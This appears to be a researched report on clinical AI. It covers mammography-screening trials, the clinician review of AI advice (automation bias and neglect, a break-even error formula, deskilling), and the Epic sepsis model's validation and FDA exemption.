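Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI and closer to routine practice. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose for each one whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara. The AI group included every examination for which at least one of the two had used the software.

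Vara's software gives no assessment of many images. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" because they looked clearly unsuspicious. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the images normal, so it doesn't influence the radiologist's first opinion. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but for many women the other radiologist was reading without AI and might have flagged some of them.

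Letting radiologists choose their software caused a serious problem for the analysis. They could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before deciding which software to open. Some read the tagged images quickly in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because it had better zoom and partly because consensus meetings were easier when everyone used the same viewer. The group without AI therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious images and would have had a higher cancer rate even if AI made no difference.

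The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that it would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each examination in the AI group a weight of 1 − *e* and each one in the control group a weight of *e*. If a pair of radiologists used AI for 95% of their normal-tagged examinations, each of those AI readings gets a weight of only 0.05, because there are hardly any comparable readings without AI. Most of the weight goes to examinations that had a realistic chance of being in either group.

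| Measure per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were 2.5% lower (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Before weighting, recalls were higher with AI, so the conclusion that AI did not increase them depends entirely on the weighting. Eisemann and colleagues tested the weighting with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. That is encouraging, but the interval of −9.9% to 11.6% leaves room for a moderate bias. Some of the researchers work for Vara. PRAIM mostly adds to the evidence that AI helps two readers find more cancers in ordinary practice, and its evidence would be much weaker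 without MASAI's randomisation.

It also raises more concern about overdiagnosis. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the additional cancers. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The published results do not include interval cancers.

### The people behind the risk score

Both products depend on extensive earlier work by radiologists. Vara trained its models on more than two million images, with labels from radiologists' reports, biopsies and, for normal images, the results of later screenings. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 images. Vara then set the thresholds on past German screening data so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged "normal". In MASAI, ScreenPoint calibrated the scores, and the researchers decided that only examinations with a score of 10 would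 go to a second reader.

In both studies, the reference standard for detected cancers was biopsy or surgery, not a radiologist's opinion. To find missed cancers, the MASAI team needed the regional cancer registry and two years of follow-up. Vara monitored its software during PRAIM and updated the AI models three times without using study data.

With a risk score, a few people can therefore decide in advance how much attention each woman's images will get. That seems reasonable when the score threshold only determines which women's images get a second reader. The decision matters more if a low score means that no one reads the images.

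### Leaving the lowest-risk images unread

Researchers have studied this idea for years using past mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation in which AI alone cleared the normal images, which cut radiologists' workload by 62.6% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar calculation on PRAIM, assuming that radiologists did not read any image tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

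The calculation counts the 20 cancers that radiologists found among normal-tagged images in the AI group as missed, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did in the study. It probably also overstates the savings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a normal-tagged image and 67 seconds on other images, so leaving 56.7% of examinations unread would save somewhat less than half their reading time.

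A Spanish trial called AITIC tested AI-only clearance on live screening. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 31,301 women in Córdoba had their images assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read them without AI. In parallel, the version of Transpara used in MASAI classified every examination scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. In MASAI, one radiologist still read the examinations in this low-risk range.

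The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread by radiologists and reduced readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 by double reading, but increased recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, a larger increase than the trial's limit allowed. It missed 24 cancers that double reading found, but found 54 others that double reading did not. Eleven of the 24 missed cancers were in the unread examinations, and radiologists using AI read the other 13 but did not recall the women.

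ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 cancers with the 54 but omits the 13, which makes the company's product look better. More usefully, the company also reports that only one of the two radiologists in the standard reading had noticed 91% of the 11 unread cancers, so a single human reader might have caught only about half of them. Two radiologists would have needed almost 40,000 readings to find all 11, or roughly 3,600 for each cancer. A programme short of staff could reasonably decide to spend that time on the higher-scoring images instead.

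AITIC could not compare interval cancers, because every woman also had a standard double reading and none was cleared by the software alone. MASAI did measure interval cancers, but at least one human read each woman's images. A randomised trial in which no human reads one group's low-risk images would fill this important gap. It would have to be large because cancers are rare among those images.

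### What guidelines and programmes accept

Official advice is more cautious than the trial results. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines panel suggests using AI to support two readers but suggests against replacing them with one AI-supported reader. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new Italian guidelines suggest letting AI select which mammograms need one reader and which need two, as MASAI did, but advise against using AI to replace the second reader. Under both the suggested approach and the one advised against, one radiologist and one program assess the images of a woman with a low score, but the suggested approach keeps two human readers for a woman with a high score.

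ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack radiologists, even though there is no agreement on how best to use it. Alexander Katalinic, the senior researcher on PRAIM, told AuntMinnieEurope in *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe?* that programmes using AI can justifiably give up human double reading. PRAIM kept two readers, so the support for this view comes from MASAI and simulations. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* describes a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites, which should help to settle where AI fits best.

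### Who answers for a missed cancer

In MASAI, a radiologist made the final decision about every woman, so responsibility for a missed cancer would presumably stay with the radiologist and the screening programme. If AI alone clears an image, no clinician has seen it. Eisemann and colleagues say the legal implications still need assessment before AI replaces human double reading.

ScreenPoint Medical says that the European certificate and US clearance for its Transpara software do not cover autonomous use, and that doctors should not base decisions solely on the software's analysis. A screening programme that left images unread because of Transpara's score would be using the product outside its intended use, and could hardly expect the company to accept liability as the maker of the eye-screening software does. Before programmes could use such software this way with approval, a maker would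 have to apply for a device that clears images by itself, and a regulator would have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

A programme would also need a way to notice if the software got worse. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran AITIC, wrote in their paper that automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI must come first, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Having radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared images would be a weak check. At the rate seen in AITIC, a sample of 2,000 would contain about one cancer that two radiologists could find, so even a doubling of the miss rate would be hard to detect. Cancer registries would eventually show a rise in interval cancers, but only after a year or two of further screening.

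## Experiments on clinicians who check AI advice

A breast-screening programme that leaves low-risk images unread by radiologists gives up a human check. The value of that check depends on how radiologists respond to the AI's output. Most AI medical devices rely on a similar check by a clinician, and makers, hospitals and regulators generally assume that it makes care safer. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments with radiologists and physicians, and recently in a trial with thousands of patients in Kenya.

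### Errors caught and errors added

A reviewer can correct an AI's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs. The error rate after the review is then

final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)w

Here p(1 − d) counts the AI errors that get past the clinician, and (1 − p)w counts the errors that the clinician adds. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the clinician catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, the result is

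0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 4.9%

Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong. If a clinician corrects 200 of these but introduces errors into 190 of the 9,500 correct ones, 490 errors remain, only ten fewer than without the check.

The review breaks even when the errors removed equal the errors added:

pd = (1 − p)w, so p = w / (d + w)

This clinician's review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the clinician would raise the error rate to about 2.6%. To reduce errors, a reviewer of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time has to be more than four times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. That ratio rises to 19 at an AI error rate of 5% and to 99 at 1%. So the more accurate the AI is, the better its reviewer has to be, unless the errors the reviewer catches are much worse than the ones the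 reviewer adds.

That exception matters in medicine. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless recall, a reviewer who catches cancers but also causes some needless recalls can be worth having even when total errors rise. The formula also holds *d* and *w* fixed, although both probably depend on how often the clinician sees the AI fail.

Clinicians can accept the machine's output too readily (automation bias), which lowers *d*. They can also give it too little weight, which economists call automation neglect, and this raises *w*.

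### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Each radiologist read some X-rays with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality, but it had no access to the clinical history. Five chest specialists at another hospital provided the reference standard.

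The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average and slowed them by about 4%. Their estimates did move noticeably towards its predictions. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and they did harm when it was uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using a model of how people change their minds:

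log-odds with AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + c × (log-odds without AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both this evidence (b) and their own prior belief (c). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for c, which means they gave the AI's evidence too little weight, a pattern called automation neglect. If a radiologist thinks an abnormality has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI offers independent evidence that is nine times as likely if it is present as if it is absent, an ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 69%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to about 34%.

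The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 22.5% of the assessments, accounting for this overlap changed whether the prediction was a reason to raise or lower the estimate.

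The study judged accuracy against expert opinion, which can be wrong, and used an academic AI model from 2019. The radiologists also worked without the pressure of live care. But they were as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Individual results varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI.

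### Physicians who work with a language model

Language models explain their advice in sentences, which a physician might find easier to weigh than a probability. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 and their usual reference tools with physicians who had only the tools. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants, about half of them still in training, had an hour for up to six written cases and were graded on their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The two groups' scores differed by only two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

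Two later trials found larger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians followed set procedures for working with the AI instead of consulting it as they liked. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 physicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group wrote down their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three.

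| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cases, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians without AI |
| Set procedures for working with AI (2025) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 (2026) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores cannot be compared between rows because the trials measured different things. The large gain in the kidney trial is partly because its control group had no other reference sources. But in all three trials, the clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone.

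The kidney doctors passed over much of GPT-5's good advice. GPT-5 was wrong in 22.9% of cases, and the physicians who had seen its suggestions were wrong in 42.5%. By the review formula, they must have missed the right diagnosis in at least about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5 had it, and in more if they caught any of its errors. The physicians corrected 85 of the 178 answers they had first got wrong when GPT-5 was right.

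In that trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 probably include all the initially correct answers, even those where GPT-5 agreed with the physician. If so, the figure is a poor measure of how well physicians resist bad advice.

Experiments outside medicine have had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. People who are worse than the AI at a task presumably can't tell which of its outputs to reject, so their review is weakest on the tasks the AI does best.

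Written cases are easier for a model than real patients, because whoever wrote the case has already chosen the relevant facts and made sure there is one right answer. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models outperformed human comparators in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. If the AI's error rate is much higher in a clinic than on written cases, a clinician's review is more useful there than these trials suggest. This is the most serious objection to drawing conclusions from the trials. The age of many of the models is a weaker objection, because a better model lowers *p* and so raises the standard a reviewer has to meet.

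### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers have to show clinicians wrong AI advice to measure how much of it they catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

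| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is *d* in the formula, and *w* is 100% minus the middle column, or about 18% for the most experienced group. These values give a break-even AI error rate of roughly 28%. That is surely too pessimistic for real screening, because many of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories that lead to the same decision, and because radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI than without it. The difference between the three experience levels is more informative. A hospital that gives AI to its least experienced readers, who arguably need it most, also gets the weakest check on the AI's mistakes.

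Clinicians trained to evaluate AI advice can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers. Each physician worked through six written cases with ordinary reference tools and advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% and the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

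That difference is an average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of that gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and accuracy was lower when the AI's advice was wrong.

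An AI with errors planted in half of its cases is unlike any product a hospital would buy. Participants who notice a few errors may become suspicious and catch more than they would at work, where errors are rarer and the working day is longer than a study session. Planted errors may also be more or less persuasive than a model's own errors. These experiments give firm evidence that automation bias exists in medicine, but the size of *d* in routine care is still mostly unknown.

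### A trial with patients in Kenya

Few trials have measured what clinicians do with a language model's advice while treating patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran the largest, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, at 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have three years of training and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

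The tool reverses the usual order by having the AI check the clinician's work. The clinical officer examines the patient and writes the notes, then GPT-4o reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with its comments. Red means a critical concern. The officer decides what to do about it. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. Failures included missed diagnoses and symptoms that persisted and brought the patient back. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the estimate favoured the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the groups saw their patients at different clinics. The interval is compatible with no effect, but Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial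 to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Clinicians in the AI group wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

A panel of six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red signals. They rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 sound pieces of advice. The panel thought that only 284 of the 1,000 decisions were clinically justified. The officers may sometimes have had good reasons that they never wrote down, such as a patient who refused a test. Still, in this trial, neglecting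 good advice looks like a much bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

The tool interrupted clinicians after they had made up their minds and left them free to carry on, so they were perhaps more likely to ignore its advice than to rely on it too much. A tool that writes the first draft might produce more automation bias. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for their time. A stronger model would give better advice, but this advice was already mostly sound and the clinicians often did not act on it.

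*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used a deployed tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Their agreement with the AI was asymmetric and kept changing over time. The study interprets this as active judgement rather than passive acceptance or rejection. Good judgement in one hospital would not rule out passive acceptance or rejection in another, and the experiments suggest that both are common.

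### Skills that fade with use

Clinicians who review AI output for years may lose some of the skills they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as a machine does more, yet they must take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to modern AI and conclude that overseeing it wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their evidence comes mostly from outside medicine, including studies of programmers and essay writers.

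The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced software for spotting polyps and some after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

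The study did not randomise doctors, and its before-and-after comparison cannot separate a loss of skill from possible changes in patients, workload or staff between the two periods. It also measured doctors working without AI, not doctors checking it. The link to the review formula is therefore indirect, but it is plausible because a doctor who no longer notices a subtle polyp unaided is unlikely to notice that the software has missed it.

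If clinicians' skills do fade, a trial that lasts a few months will overestimate how well their review protects patients after several years. The effect would be hardest to detect in new doctors, who may never acquire the skills and so would have no earlier performance to compare against.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The evidence is mixed on whether showing clinicians how uncertain an AI is helps them decide when to trust it. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's probabilities, and the radiologists did worst when those probabilities were uncertain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, had more success with a simpler signal. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked on six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians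 also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in benchmark tests, together with a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers set the traffic light by averaging ratings from three other language models. These models may be better at spotting planted errors than errors a language model makes on its own, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The method needs to be tested on natural errors before hospitals can rely on it.

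*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written explanations of AI advice do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make clinicians trust a wrong recommendation more.

A clinician can also form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI that answers first. An independent first read should therefore help against automation bias, but it may worsen neglect, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given. More than half of the kidney doctors who first answered wrongly kept their answers after GPT-5 offered the right one. Before the doctors saw any advice, 25.4% of the GPT-5 group's answers were correct, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The GPT-5 group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the two groups may simply have differed.

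Training seems to help clinicians use good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The physicians in the planted-error trial had also been trained, but the errors still misled them.

Agarwal and colleagues propose sending each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, because radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own poorly. The AI takes the cases where it is confident, and radiologists take those where it is uncertain. In their data, this made decisions more accurate than those of radiologists working alone and saved about $4.90 per case, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. When they assumed that a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. When they assumed a very high cost for a missed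 diagnosis, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about, and sending the rest to radiologists, is the only remedy that avoids the weaknesses of review altogether. But no one looks at a case when the AI is confident and wrong, so the safety of this approach depends on how often that happens. Agarwal and colleagues considered one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist who reads an X-ray for pneumonia may notice a tumour. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they get only the hard ones.

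### Who carries the blame for a missed error

Some critics of human review argue that a reviewer who cannot catch errors mostly serves to take the blame, because a clinician who approves an output usually becomes at least partly responsible for it. Whether the clinician can catch an error depends on the time available, the information on the screen and the number of cases per hour, and the maker and the hospital control most of these. If the clinician misses the error, the patient is no safer than without a review, but the maker and the hospital can point to the clinician who approved the output, so they have less reason to improve the product or the working conditions. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, the clinician would have approved all 490 errors that remained after review, although 300 were the AI's own mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI in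 general, that oversight is left almost entirely to users who lack the means to do it.

Defenders of review reply that the formula omits some of what a clinician contributes. A radiologist knows the patient's history, and having that history improved accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. A physician can also notice that a device is being used on the wrong kind of patient, explain a decision to the family, or stop a bizarre recommendation that would do great harm. A person who is accountable for a decision also has a reason to check it carefully, though there is little experimental support for this last point. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy, which had no significant effect, but a lawsuit is a stronger incentive than a bonus.

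The reply is a persuasive defence of involving clinicians, but it does not justify making them answer for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. European law already expects the people who oversee high-risk AI to stay alert to automation bias, but alertness alone did not protect the trained physicians in Pakistan from it. It would be fairer to base the clinician's share of the blame on measured values of *d* and *w*. A hospital could estimate *d* by giving its staff test cases with known errors, under normal time pressure, and estimate *w* by following up the outputs they override. If the staff catch few errors, the hospital should change the working conditions or stop counting the review as a safeguard. Measuring these values takes expert time, as the Kenyan trial showed with its panel of six physicians, who each had 10 to 16 years of experience.

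## Monitoring and updating a model in use: the Epic sepsis alert and FDA change plans

A clinician who checks AI advice cannot tell from a single case how often the software is wrong, and the error rate can change after release. Someone has to follow the software's results across thousands of patients and decide when to correct it. Epic Systems released its sepsis alert in 2018, but outside researchers did not publish an evaluation until 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

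Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official estimate that one in three patients who die in a hospital have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis while sepsis is developing, and that studies link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A reliable warning a few hours early would be valuable.

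### A model trained on doctors' suspicions

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's electronic records system, so their computers already held the data its sepsis model needed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model.

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs:

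log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, the x's are inputs such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the b's are weights learned in training. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Epic trained this model without having clinicians label patients. It counted patients as septic if a hospital had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This took much less expert work than the grading behind the eye-screening software, but it trained the model to predict what doctors already suspected, and antibiotics were even among the inputs. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," said Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who later tested the model.

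### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the Epic model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

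sensitivity = (2,552 − 1,709) / 2,552 = 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%

positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 were not already getting antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 patients flagged. MedCity News (2021) reports concern that the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

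The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened and got 0.63.

In Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse than reported* (2021), Epic said the study lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. Hospitals can tune the alert threshold, but that would only have traded missed cases for false alarms and left the AUC unchanged, because the AUC summarises performance at every threshold. Epic's reply also left the final testing to hospitals, which commonly install such tools without testing them. Singh thought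 the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

Later studies found that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital and on when the scores were taken. When researchers counted only scores from before treatment, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to Dutta and colleagues. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

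A model that predicts poorly can still help if it makes staff look at a patient sooner. In a randomised project at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics faster when the emergency department received the alerts. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that outcomes improved without an increase in harmful treatment. Other hospitals might not get the same benefit, because MetroHealth treats a different mix of patients than Michigan's referral hospital does, and its pharmacists also received the alerts.

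### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines worsening organ function with a suspected infection. It also let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients' data. The new model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

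Two large evaluations of Epic's updated sepsis model appeared in 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just switched to the updated model. Dutta and colleagues ran it as a shadow deployment on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

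| | Version 1, Michigan (2021 study) | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (fixed for the comparison) | 82% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% | 11% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 18% | about 5–19% | 21% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the studies used different definitions, thresholds and kinds of patients. But Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site and threshold. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

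The new version still produces many false alarms. If each 15-minute score is counted separately, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and this limitation excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis.

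Hospitals cannot copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Among the same Mass General Brigham patients, 2,366 had sepsis under the definition that the government uses for hospital quality reports and 5,832 had it under Sepsis-3. The AUC was 0.94 under the government definition and 0.89 under Sepsis-3.

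Neither study tested whether version 2 saves lives. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Epic built the new version, but each customer decided whether and when to switch.

### How decision support can avoid FDA review

Software such as Epic's can reach hospitals without FDA review if it qualifies for an exemption that Congress created in 2016 in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

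1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

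A sepsis score calculated from the chart can plausibly meet the first two, because the FDA generally does not treat occasional vital-sign readings as a pattern. The third and fourth are harder to meet. A maker can show how much each input added to a logistic regression score, but a model that combines hundreds of decision trees is much harder to follow. Improving the model may therefore have weakened its claim to the exemption. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on a sepsis tool with FDA authorisation, so at least one company sought authorisation instead of relying on the exemption.

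The FDA published revised guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

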